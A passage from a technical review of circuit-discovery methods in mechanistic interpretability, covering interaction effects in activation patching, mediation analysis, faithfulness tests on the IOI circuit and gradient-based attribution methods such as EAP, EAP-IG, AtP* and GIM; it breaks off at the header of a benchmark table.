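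But the neurons' effects were close to additive. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted by more than the noise cut-off, although smaller interactions could have gone undetected. Non-overlapping subsets were also much more common when the model was unsure of its answer. Yavuz found them in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, and in 4 of 13 where it led by more, but chose the 4-logit threshold after looking at some of the data. When the lead is small, either half of a roughly additive group may be enough to overturn it.

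Other researchers have built on the labels. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same scheme to study how further training changes circuits. *CLUE* (2025) uses it to remove selected knowledge from a model, treating ADDER gates as OR gates in the circuit to be forgotten and as AND gates in the circuit to be kept. For uses like these, the labels could serve as a shortlist for direct measurement, since a circuit of 100 edges has only 4,950 pairs to test.

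## The interaction hidden in a single-component patching score

Noising and denoising the same component can give very different scores. Chen and colleagues used this difference to sort edges into types, but its size is also worth measuring. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the difference equals how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. Their argument comes from mediation analysis, which epidemiologists use to work out how a cause produces its effect.

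### Mediation analysis

Mediation analysis divides the effect of a *treatment* on an *outcome* into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, the *mediator*, and a part that doesn't. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, give the example of radiation, which can damage the gonads and so cause infertility. The damage is irreversible, so it causes infertility even after exposure ends. This is pure mediation, because the mediator, gonadal damage, has its effect with or without the treatment.

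They contrast this with acid reflux, which inflames the oesophagus and can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it leads to cancer only while the reflux continues. The mediator (inflammation) therefore has an effect only when the treatment (reflux) is present, which they call mediated interaction.

When a treatment interacts with its mediator, there may be no single answer to how much of the effect goes through the mediator. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells Judea Pearl and Mackenzie's example of a drug that activates a protein and then attacks a disease together with it. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works without the other. If we give patients the drug but block the protein, they stay ill, so the whole effect seems to go through the protein. But they also stay ill if we activate the protein without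 giving the drug, so none of the effect seems to go through it.

In a transformer, the treatment is the switch from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, the mediator is a component, and the outcome is the metric. Noising corresponds to blocking the protein, and denoising to activating it without the drug.

### Four runs and three quantities

Two prompts and two values for the component make four possible runs. Here they are with invented logit differences:

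| Prompt | Component's value | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 3.0 |
| clean | corrupted (noising) | 2.7 |
| corrupted | clean (denoising) | 2.0 |
| corrupted | corrupted | 0.0 |

The noising score is 3.0 − 2.7 = 0.3. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call it the *natural indirect effect*, or NIE. The denoising score is 2.0 − 0.0 = 2.0, the *pure indirect effect*, or PIE. The difference between the two scores is the interaction term, INT:

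INT = NIE − PIE = 3.0 − 2.7 − 2.0 + 0.0 = −1.7

So a noising score is always PIE + INT. In this example, a component that can supply two thirds of the behaviour gets a score of only a tenth of it. (Pearl originally used "natural indirect effect" for what is here the PIE, so the terms can mean different things in other papers.)

To see why INT measures an interaction, consider the residual stream just after the component has written to it. The stream is a sum r + h, where h is the component's output and r is everything that bypasses the component. For an attention head, r contains the stream from before that layer and the outputs of the layer's other heads. Let r′ and h′ be the values on the corrupted prompt, and let F be the metric that results when the rest of the model runs on a given stream. Then

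PIE = F(r′ + h) − F(r′ + h′)

NIE = F(r + h) − F(r + h′)

Both scores measure the effect of replacing h′ with h. Denoising measures it while the bypass carries corrupted information, so only the component can supply information from the clean prompt. Noising measures it while the bypass carries clean information. If the effect is the same in both cases, INT is zero. Otherwise, the noising score includes the difference, but that score alone isn't enough to determine its size.

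Every component in a transformer has such a bypass, because the residual stream it reads from also continues past it. The same four runs also define INT for an edge. For an edge, the patched value is the sender's output as it enters one receiver, and the bypass includes everything the sender passes to other components.

### Why INT has the opposite sign

INT has the opposite sign to I(A, B), the pairwise interaction defined earlier. The comparison treats the bypass as a second component. Removing the bypass alone means giving it corrupted values while the component stays clean, which is the denoising run. In the example, removing the component lowers the metric by 0.3, removing the bypass lowers it by 1.0, and removing both lowers it by 3.0. So I = 3.0 − 0.3 − 1.0 = +1.7, while INT is −1.7.

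I and INT have opposite signs because I is calculated from drops and INT from outputs. A drop is the clean output minus the patched output, so each patched output has opposite signs in the two formulas. A negative INT suggests redundancy between the component and its bypass, and a positive INT suggests joint dependence. In the drug example, INT is +1 and I is −1, the value for an AND gate. For pairs of components, Vaidyanathan and colleagues use a separate quantity, cross-interaction, which has the same sign as I.

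### When the two scores agree

INT is a case of the curvature formula for two changes to the same input. Its size depends on how far the change of prompt moves the component's output, how far it moves the bypass, and how curved the rest of the model is between those points. It is therefore small if the prompts are close, or if the rest of the model is nearly affine (a linear function plus a constant) over that range. When the researchers gradually moved the values of six IOI heads from clean to corrupted, the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

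They also ranked all the heads of a model by each score and calculated the correlation between the rankings. These are the results for GPT-2 small:

| Task | What the corruption changes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | one word, between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | swaps the two names | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | last two digits of the starting year | 0.513 |
| IOI | replaces the names with three unrelated ones (ABC) | 0.509 |

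Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the two prompts are in meaning. The number of altered words is a poor measure of this similarity, since the greater-than prompts differ in only one number.

The correlations were lower in larger models, down to 0.15 for IOI with the ABC corruption in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for greater-than in GPT-2 XL. These figures may exaggerate the practical disagreement. A rank correlation gives the order of heads that hardly matter the same weight as the order of the top ones, and larger models have more heads.

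INT is almost absent from transformers compiled with Tracr, which researchers use to test circuit discovery methods. Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so the correct circuit is known in advance. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching had any effect.

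Tracr stores each variable in its own directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only if an operation combines the component's output with something else that the corruption changes, for example by comparing two counts. A discovery method can therefore do very well on Tracr programs without handling the interactions found in trained models.

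### What each ranking loses on IOI

The most detailed results are for IOI in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 prompt pairs with the ABC corruption. This table shows eight of the 26 circuit heads, with their ranks among all 144 heads from most positive to most negative:

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
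| 9.6 | name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 9.0 | backup name mover | +0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 4.11 | previous-token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

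Head 9.9 raises the logit difference by 2.575 when its clean output is patched into a corrupted run, but noising it lowers the difference by only 0.294. Noising head 9.6 even improves the model's answer, which makes the head look harmful. A researcher who keeps the heads with the highest positive scores would discard head 9.6. One who ranks heads by absolute score would rank it ninth and keep it, but would probably conclude that it works against the right name.

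Noising also lowers the ranks of the four backup heads that behave most like name movers, from 4–12 to 15–128. But only head 9.0 falls out of the top 26, the size of the known circuit, so the drop is limited for the other three.

Denoising instead misses the early part of the circuit. Of the nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads, only 5.5 ranks in the top 26 by PIE, while all nine do by noising. Head 8.6 has the highest noising score in the model but ranks 133rd by denoising. These heads send the name movers a signal about which name not to copy. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt, which contains neither Mary nor John, so the name movers have no "Mary" to copy even if they get the right signal.

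The results therefore depend heavily on the corrupted prompt. If the corruption swaps the two names instead, both prompts contain a repeated name, and INT nearly disappears. None of the four induction heads then ranks in the top 26 under noising, although head 5.5 ranks second with the ABC corruption. The PIE also varies a lot between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, its standard deviation was larger than the absolute value of its mean.

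### Two kinds of backup head

INT compares a component with everything that bypasses it, so it doesn't show which other components are involved. For example, induction head 5.5 and negative name mover 10.7 both have a positive INT. To tell such cases apart, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated pairs of heads. The cross-interaction was negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head, as we would expect if the S-inhibition heads use what the earlier heads write. It was positive for all eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover, because the negative name movers do less harm without S-inhibition.

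The four backup heads that behave like name movers all have a negative INT, which suggests that they are redundant with the name movers. If so, ablating all three name movers should raise their noising scores. But the scores for heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 changed by less than 0.02. Something else must make these heads matter less in the clean run, and the study doesn't identify it.

Other backup heads did respond to the loss of the name movers. The score of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, although its INT is only −0.07. Head 11.2 hurts the answer in the intact model, with a score of −0.36, but helps it by 0.24 once the name movers are gone. Its INT is +0.002, so a researcher who looked only at INT would conclude that the head doesn't interact with anything.

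This doesn't quite contradict Wang and colleagues, who chose the backup heads by their direct effect on the logits after removing the name movers. A noising score also includes how later components respond, which can offset a change in the direct effect.

### Faithfulness as one large patch

A faithfulness test is also a form of noising, but it patches everything outside the circuit at once, which for the IOI circuit means 118 heads. By the Möbius expansion, the loss equals the sum of the heads' separate noising scores plus the interactions within every group of two or more of those heads, including 6,903 pairs. The heads can therefore all have low scores and still cause a large loss together, or the interactions can cancel large separate effects.

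The 118 heads outside the circuit also interact with it. This interaction is so negative (about −2.5) that corrupting all 144 heads causes a smaller drop (3.68) than corrupting the 26 circuit heads alone (4.75). This happened on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few odd prompts don't explain it.

The faithfulness test measures only the other heads' contribution while the circuit is working, which is 1.44. When the circuit is corrupted, the same heads lower the logit difference by 1.08. A faithfulness score therefore describes how the rest of the model behaves in one state, and could be quite different in another.

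The figure of 1.44 is also much larger than the 0.46 that Wang and colleagues reported for the same 26 heads. They replaced activations with averages over many ABC prompts, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced them with values from one paired prompt.

### How the test changes the score

Miller and colleagues examined this kind of discrepancy in 2024. They listed six choices in designing an ablation test, such as whether to ablate nodes or edges, which replacement values to use, and which token positions to ablate. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

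They then varied how they tested the IOI circuit. Ablating with values from a single prompt instead of average values lowered the score, and so did ablating at every token position. The circuit scored higher on prompts where the repeated name comes first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John". Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave a higher score than averaging the logit differences first.

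In one compiled model, the correct circuit depends on the ablation method. At each position, the model outputs the share of earlier characters that are "x", and one of its edges carries only information about position. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge has to be in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces the edge's value with its value from another input, which carries the same position information, so the edge can be left out. Three discovery methods that used resampling seemed to make mistakes when researchers compared their circuits with the correct circuit for zero ablation. When researchers set up all three to ablate edges and compared their circuits with the correct one for resampling, the methods made no mistakes.

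Miller and colleagues also found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and took the wide variation as a sign that the circuit fails on many examples. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) offers a less worrying explanation. The score divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect. If the model's effect on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the score is 2,100%, although the two differ by only 0.2.

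The most extreme scores in their experiments did come from prompts where the model's effect was close to zero, and the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. This happened even when they built a separate circuit for each prompt. Their explanation accounts for the outliers but not for the differences between ablation methods, which also appear in typical scores.

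### Circuits that fail on another version of the task

If the effect of a component depends on the state of the rest of the model, a circuit found on one set of prompts may not work on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They used several versions of each of four tasks (for example, IOI with two people and IOI with three) on GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For each pair of versions, they checked whether the circuit found on one was faithful on the other.

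| Result | All tasks | IOI only |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits work on the other version | 43 | 3 |
| Only one does | 86 | 14 |
| Neither does | 7 | 4 |

Some of the failures were large. In one task, the model reads a list of objects and the boxes they are in, then names the object in a certain box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

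A high faithfulness score also doesn't show that the model uses a single mechanism. When Rai and colleagues mixed the box questions with arithmetic, they got one circuit that scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes. Almost all of the mixed circuit's edges came from the circuits found on each task separately, so it seems to combine two mechanisms.

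Wu and colleagues found that even for subject–verb agreement, the circuit depends on how the prompt is worded. In GPT-2 small, the prompt templates formed two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. In one case, they used a circuit from one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another, and the model moved towards singular verbs instead. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the task can be phrased in unlimited ways.

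Part of the variation is sampling noise. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact patching scores for the edges of GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. They also built circuits with gradient-based methods and compared them by Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges across both. The average index was 0.80 between paraphrased datasets but only 0.56 between random resamples of the same dataset. They recommend that researchers always report this stability. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that edge attribution patching on IOI finds different circuits when only the names change.

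But different edges don't necessarily mean different mechanisms. In the copying experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues, circuits found on rare and common tokens had different edges but worked on each other's prompts. The same tests could detect a real difference, because they distinguished two rules that relied on different components in small transformers the researchers had trained to follow both. The failures that Rai and colleagues found are therefore stronger evidence of separate mechanisms than low overlap between edges is.

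Circuits also look more stable if we consider whole components instead of edges. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, built a circuit for each example in six tasks, using models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. With one method, a median of 89% of a circuit's components appeared in the circuits for at least half of the task's examples. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Much of the apparent stability may therefore come from components that every task needs.

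None of these studies measured INT, so we don't know how much of the variation between prompts comes from interactions.

### Reporting INT instead of removing it

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report INT instead of trying to remove it. Each of the obvious ways to remove it has a drawback. Denoising loses the early heads of the IOI circuit, closely matched prompts hide the induction heads, and testing every combination of components takes far too much computation.

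This advice comes from Ikram and VanderWeele, who point out that mediated interaction can reflect a real process. Clownfish are all born male, and one male in a group becomes female. The group is needed to produce the female, and she can have offspring only with a male, so the entire effect of the group on the number of offspring is mediated interaction. Subtracting it as a nuisance would remove the whole effect. Similarly, the INT of head 5.5 arises because its signal is useful only to heads that have the right names to choose from.

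If a noising study takes its corrupted values from a paired prompt, it already has three of the four runs needed to compute INT, so reporting it takes only one more patched run per component. A large INT means the score may change with the prompt or with the state of other components. A small INT is less informative, because interactions with different components can cancel, as they seem to for head 11.2.

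It is also unclear how well the interpretation of INT extends beyond IOI. Wang and colleagues had already sorted the heads of that circuit by function, partly by ablating whole groups, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues could check their INT values against known roles. They acknowledge that components in other models and tasks may not divide so neatly by function, and that INT would be hard to interpret if each function were spread over many components. For their other case study, on the early MLPs in the greater-than task, they had no earlier measurements of pairs to compare with.

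## Gradient scores from the clean run and their corrections

Running the model once per patched component is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small but not for small parts of large models. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model processing a 1,024-token prompt. Most automatic methods therefore use gradients to estimate the results of patching instead of running each patch.

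### Every edge from one backward pass

Patching the edge from component *u* to component *v* changes the input of *v* from x to x + d, where d = z′_u − z_u. Write M(x) for the metric as a function of this one input, with later components responding as usual. For a small change,

M(x + d) ≈ M(x) + g·d

where g is the gradient of M at the clean input. The drop from patching the edge is M(x) − M(x + d), so

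estimated drop = (z_u − z′_u) · g

Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses this score. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024) built EAP on an earlier approximation by Neel Nanda.

The method is fast because the outputs z_u and z′_u depend only on the sender, and the gradient g depends only on the receiver. One run on each prompt gives the outputs for every sender. All edges into a receiver share the same gradient because they add to the same sum, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every receiver. Scoring each of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small then takes a dot product instead of a run of the model. The researchers average the absolute scores over prompt pairs and keep the edges with the highest averages.

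The metric must have a non-zero gradient on the clean run. This rules out the KL divergence from the intact model's own prediction. That divergence is at its minimum of zero on the clean run, so its gradient is also zero and every edge would score zero.

### What the clean gradient leaves out

EAP leaves out the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, ½ dᵀHd, where H is the Hessian, so it can misjudge the effect of a single edge. Adding up the scores of two edges into the same input also leaves out the cross term d₁ᵀHd₂, which is minus their interaction. Either error can occur without the other.

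The toy gates have only the second. AND is ab, and its gradient with respect to a is b, which is 1 when both inputs are on. OR is a + b − ab, and its gradient with respect to a is 1 − b, which is 0 when both inputs are on. EAP therefore predicts a drop of 1 for each input of an AND gate and 0 for each input of an OR gate. Both predictions are exact because each formula is linear in a when b is fixed. EAP misses OR inputs for the same reason that exact noising does, so a more accurate gradient method wouldn't help.

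The softmax example, in which two heads each add 4 to an attention score, shows both errors. The slope of the attention weight is about 0.0003, so EAP predicts a drop of 0.0013 for each head. The true drop is 0.018, about 13 times as large. Removing both heads lowers the weight by 0.50, nearly 190 times the sum of the two predictions.

EAP can also overestimate an edge's effect. Syed and colleagues compared its scores with exact patching in a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The scores explained 27% of the variance in the exact effects, and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, so the exact effects were typically about half the size of the estimates. When they moved the edge with the largest overestimate towards its corrupted value, the effect rose steeply and then levelled off.

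Yet EAP did better than ACDC, which uses exact patching, at recovering the circuits that researchers had found by hand for IOI and greater-than. ACDC did better on the documentation task when it used KL divergence. Syed and colleagues point out that the hand-found circuits are imperfect. They recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then ACDC to search the rest.

### Averaging gradients along a path

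Hanna and colleagues replaced the clean gradient with an average. Their method, EAP-IG, uses *integrated gradients*, a technique for attributing a prediction to the input tokens. It runs the model on blends of the two prompts' token embeddings and computes

(z_u − z′_u) · (1/m) Σ g(k/m), for k from 1 to m

where g(t) is the gradient at the receiver's input when the embeddings are a fraction t of the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. If the curve is flat at the clean end but steep somewhere else, some of the steps will fall on the steep part. The researchers use m = 5, which makes the method about five times as slow as EAP. It also works with KL divergence, whose gradient isn't zero on the blends.

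In the toy gates, both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, so a = b = t. The gradient is t for AND and 1 − t for OR, and both average to one half.

| Gate | Drop without one input | Drop without both | EAP, each input | EAP-IG, each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, a + b | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AND, ab | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| OR, a + b − ab | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| XOR, a + b − 2ab | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

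EAP-IG finds both inputs of the OR gate, but it gives them the same score as the inputs of the AND gate, so the scores don't distinguish the two gates. The scores differ with m = 5 (0.6 for AND inputs and 0.4 for OR inputs), but only because the five steps include the clean end of the path and not the corrupted end. EAP-IG also gives XOR inputs a score of zero, although removing either one changes the output.

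In each row, the two EAP-IG scores add up to the drop from removing both inputs, so EAP-IG divides up a joint effect rather than estimating the effect of patching one edge alone. In the softmax example, it gives each upstream head a score of 0.25, which is half the joint drop and about 14 times the true drop from removing one alone. The sums are exact only in such simple cases, because activations inside a real model don't move in a straight line as the embeddings change.

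Hanna and colleagues tested the method on six tasks in GPT-2 small by comparing the faithfulness of circuits built from EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching scores:

- On greater-than, EAP-IG circuits were more faithful by about 0.1 at small sizes. On naming the country of a capital city, they were ahead by at least 0.2 at every size.
- On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely below 1,000 edges. Many of the heads it selected had no incoming edges, so the researchers had to prune them, and at 100 and 200 edges nothing was left. EAP had also given a low score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, which this task needs.
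- On naming the category of a word, such as "gems" for diamonds, EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges, where EAP was only halfway. Exact patching didn't reach it either.
- On IOI, EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off at about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while exact patching soon passed 0.8.

The researchers expected EAP-IG to work better because it estimated patching effects more accurately, but its errors weren't consistently smaller. Its scores correlated better with the exact scores, above 0.8 on every task, but EAP's ranking of all the edges was closer to the exact ranking. EAP-IG's ranking was closer only for roughly the top 50 edges. The gates suggest another possible reason for EAP-IG's success. A faithfulness test corrupts thousands of edges at once, so an edge's share of a joint effect may predict the result better than an accurate estimate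 of its individual effect. The researchers didn't test this.

### Making the single-component estimate accurate

Kramár and colleagues kept the single-component noising score as their target and tried to estimate it more accurately. They scored either single MLP neurons or the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads, each at one token position. They worried most about components with a large effect and a tiny estimate, because a researcher who patches the components with the highest estimates can find the overestimates but never gets to the components with the lowest estimates.

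Their method, AtP*, corrects two causes of such misses. The first correction, for flat parts of the softmax, works like this for queries:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save every head's queries.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and save the keys and attention weights.
3. Combine each corrupted query with the clean keys and apply the softmax. This gives the exact weights that patching the query would produce.
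4. Subtract the clean weights, and multiply the difference by the gradient of the metric with respect to the weights.

The method then approximates only the part of the model after the softmax. Patching one key changes the attention weights at every position that can attend to it, so for keys the method adds up the changes over those positions. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two ordinary runs.

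In the softmax example, suppose both upstream heads write to the same query. Patching that query removes both contributions, and AtP* correctly predicts the drop of 0.50. But AtP* corrects only the scores of queries and keys. The scores of the two upstream heads still depend on the gradient through the flat softmax, so each remains at 0.0013. A researcher would therefore find the important query but could miss the heads that determine it.

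The second correction, *GradDrop*, deals with effects that cancel. Suppose a component directly adds 1.0 to the metric and the response of later layers subtracts 0.9. The true effect is 0.1, but if the gradient overstates the response by 11%, the estimate is zero. GradDrop recomputes the scores once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's output, which is equivalent to holding the layer at its clean value. It then averages the absolute values of these estimates. If the whole response comes from one layer in a 12-layer model, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.0, and the average rises from 0 to 0.09. The method therefore helps with self-repair, but it needs one backward pass per layer.

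The researchers tested AtP* on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted how many runs each method needed to find the components with the largest effects and confirm them by patching. Plain attribution patching needed fewer runs than methods that patched components in random samples or blocks, and AtP* needed fewer still. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt that asks which country Barcelona is in, most of the improvement for attention came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop found the few most important neurons that plain attribution patching had missed. GradDrop helped less when the scores were averaged over many prompts, because the cancellations differ from prompt to prompt.

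The AtP* paper checks for effects the method still misses by patching random subsets of the components outside its top 1,024. For each component, it compares the average effect of patching subsets that contain the component with that of patching subsets that don't. If effects add, the difference estimates the component's own effect, and a statistical test uses these differences to set an upper limit on the largest effect missed.

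This test can't rule out redundancy. Suppose two inputs of an OR gate, A and B, are among the remaining components and each subset includes any given component with probability p. Removing A matters only if B is also in the subset, so the measured difference for A is p. If p is 1%, both inputs look negligible although together they account for the whole behaviour.

Zhang and Wang make the single-component estimate more accurate by adding the missing ½ dᵀHd term. A second backward pass gives the product Hd directly, so they don't need the full Hessian. In the softmax example, the correction raises the estimate from 0.0013 to 0.0040, still far below 0.018, because the curve bends too sharply for a single expansion at the clean end to be accurate. So they also split the patch into several small steps and apply the correction at each, which gives 0.016 with five steps.

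On IOI, five correction steps reduced the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects from 18.1% to 3.0% of the range of true effects in GPT-2, and from 19.8% to 3.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. A single step can increase the error, as in Pythia-410M, where it rose from 22.3% to 47.5%, but five steps reduced it to 18.0%. Head 4.11, a previous-token head in the IOI circuit, ranks 7th by exact patching and 27th by attribution patching, and a one-step correction moves it up to 12th.

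The size of the second-order term relative to the first also indicates which scores to distrust. When Zhang and Wang corrected only the heads flagged this way on IOI in GPT-2, they got 97% of the improvement for 28% of the computation. They also found that the curvature of a neuron's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the metric. They conclude that a correction has to account for the rest of the network as well as the patched component.

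None of this recovers the cross terms between components.

### Changing the rules of backpropagation

Another approach is to alter the gradient so that it reflects joint effects. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) does this with GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications). The paper starts from redundancy inside a single attention head. If a head attends to two positions that hold the same information, lowering one attention score moves weight to the other position, so the output hardly changes.

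Write s_j for the attention scores, w_j for the weights and g_j for the derivative of the metric with respect to w_j. The chain rule gives

∂M/∂s_j = w_j Σ_k w_k (g_j − g_k)

If all the positions with substantial weight contribute the same information, their g values are equal and the differences between them are zero. The other positions have weights close to zero. Every term in the sum is therefore small, even if the metric depends heavily on the weights.

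Suppose three positions have scores 6, 6 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0. Lowering the first score to 0 reduces the head's output by 0.001, while lowering both high scores to 0 reduces it by 0.33. The formula gives a gradient of only 0.0006 for each high score.

GIM runs the model normally and changes three rules in the backward pass:

- *Softmax.* It recomputes the attention weights at a temperature of 2, which halves the scores and spreads the weights more evenly. In the example, the product in the formula rises from 0.0006 to 0.012.
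- *LayerNorm.* It treats the divisor as a constant, so the gradient leaves out the rescaling that would partly make up for a removed component.
- *Products.* It halves the gradient wherever two computed quantities multiply each other. If a query of 12 and a key of 15 both depend on the same input, their product is 180. The ordinary gradient predicts that removing the input would lower the score by 360, because it credits the full 180 once through the query and once through the key.

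On the toy gates, the rule for products gives one half to each input of AND and of OR. These are the same scores as EAP-IG gives, but the rule needs only a single backward pass. However, it can halve a score that was already right. A component that writes only to the query doesn't get double credit in the first place, and Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by two is too coarse for such cases.

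They found redundant attention scores in every input they examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. In Llama-3.2-1B, the temperature rule estimated the effect of removing the two largest scores together more accurately than ordinary gradients did.

The LayerNorm and product rules seem to matter more to GIM's overall performance than the temperature rule. The researchers removed one rule at a time while using GIM to find the input words behind a prediction. On yes/no questions in Gemma-2-2B, the faithfulness measure fell from 0.59 to 0.53 without the temperature rule, to 0.37 without the LayerNorm rule, and to 0.09 without the product rule. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the temperature rule made no difference on the same questions. They ran this comparison on input words because it takes less computation than testing circuits, so the rules' relative importance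 could be different for edges.

GIM estimates single effects poorly. Zhang and Wang found it significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On IOI in GPT-2, its error for the top five heads was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching. We would expect a large gap if GIM works as intended, since joint and single effects differ wherever there is redundancy. Edin and colleagues say the right choice depends on the causal question. GIM assumes that a change always affects all the interacting attention scores, an assumption they call naive.

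*Relevance patching*, from *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), also changes the backward pass, but aims to better estimate the single-component effect. It replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining predictions. In practice, it treats LayerNorm's divisor, the attention weights and part of each activation function as constants, and halves the credit at multiplicative gates. It takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching.

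Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. This may be partly because treating attention weights as constant leaves out every path through queries and keys, as it does in attribution graphs. The researchers themselves suggest that attention needs closer analysis and more careful rules.

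### Gradients of the weights

The methods so far use gradients with respect to activations. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) instead uses gradients with respect to the model's weights, which makes it possible to rank components without corrupted prompts. Its method, *spectral circuit analysis*, uses 100 examples of a task and five paraphrases of each. It averages each example's weight gradients over the paraphrases, so that effects of the wording tend to cancel. Then, for the attention heads or the MLP of each layer, it finds the few directions that account for 95% of the variation in these averages. A component scores highly if it has a large share in those directions and if its layer's gradients point the same way across examples.

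On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the method ranked heads about as well as EAP and EAP-IG. Its top ten heads for IOI all belong to the known 26-head circuit, as do EAP-IG's. The method scores heads and MLP matrices but not edges. It also still has the problem with redundancy, because the gradient of the metric with respect to a head's weights includes the gradient with respect to the head's output as a factor. If a redundant partner makes that factor zero, the weight gradient is zero as well.

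*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports the opposite pattern, in which redundant components have large gradients. Ye trained four-layer transformers with 20 components each to reverse or sort lists of numbers, and tested them on longer lists than they had seen in training. For each component, Ye compared the size of the loss gradient with respect to its weights with the fall in accuracy after ablating it. The average rank correlation was 0.72 for reversing and only 0.27 for sorting.

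The size of a weight gradient measures how much the loss would change if training adjusted those weights. EAP instead multiplies an activation gradient by the difference in activations between two prompts, so Ye's results on weight gradients don't directly show how well EAP works. In a preliminary check on one model, Ye found a rank correlation of −0.445 between the weight gradients and activation patching results.

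In the sorting models, Ye selected components that ranked much higher by gradient than by ablation. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and removing them together lowered it by 43.8, which is 14 times the average single drop. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage expected from the individual results, but that comparison would require dividing by the sum of the single drops. When the average is used, a group of four components with perfectly additive effects would have a ratio of 4.

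Ye counts 35 such attention heads across the ten sorting models, an average of 3.5 per model. If the joint test removed about that many components, their single drops would total roughly 11 points, and the joint drop would be about four times the sum. That is still strong redundancy, but the amount varies a lot between models. In one, the average single drop was 9 points and the joint drop was 14. Even two components would give a sum of 18, more than the joint drop, so the interaction in that model was negative.

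Ye concludes that gradients overvalue these components. The joint result could also mean that ablating them one at a time undervalues them, since the group is clearly important. In the sorting models, removing the top two of these components reduced accuracy by 25.4 points, while removing the top two components that ranked much higher by ablation than by gradient reduced it by 13.9 points.

### Standings on the MIB benchmark

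Researchers now usually compare these methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, which covers several tasks and models. It builds circuits of increasing size from a method's ranking and plots their faithfulness, where 1 again means a match with the full model. Its two metrics are CPR, the area under this curve (higher is better), and CMD, which measures how far the curve is from 1 in either direction (lower is better).

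Edin and colleagues report these CPR scores on the public test set:

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Average over 11 model–task pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
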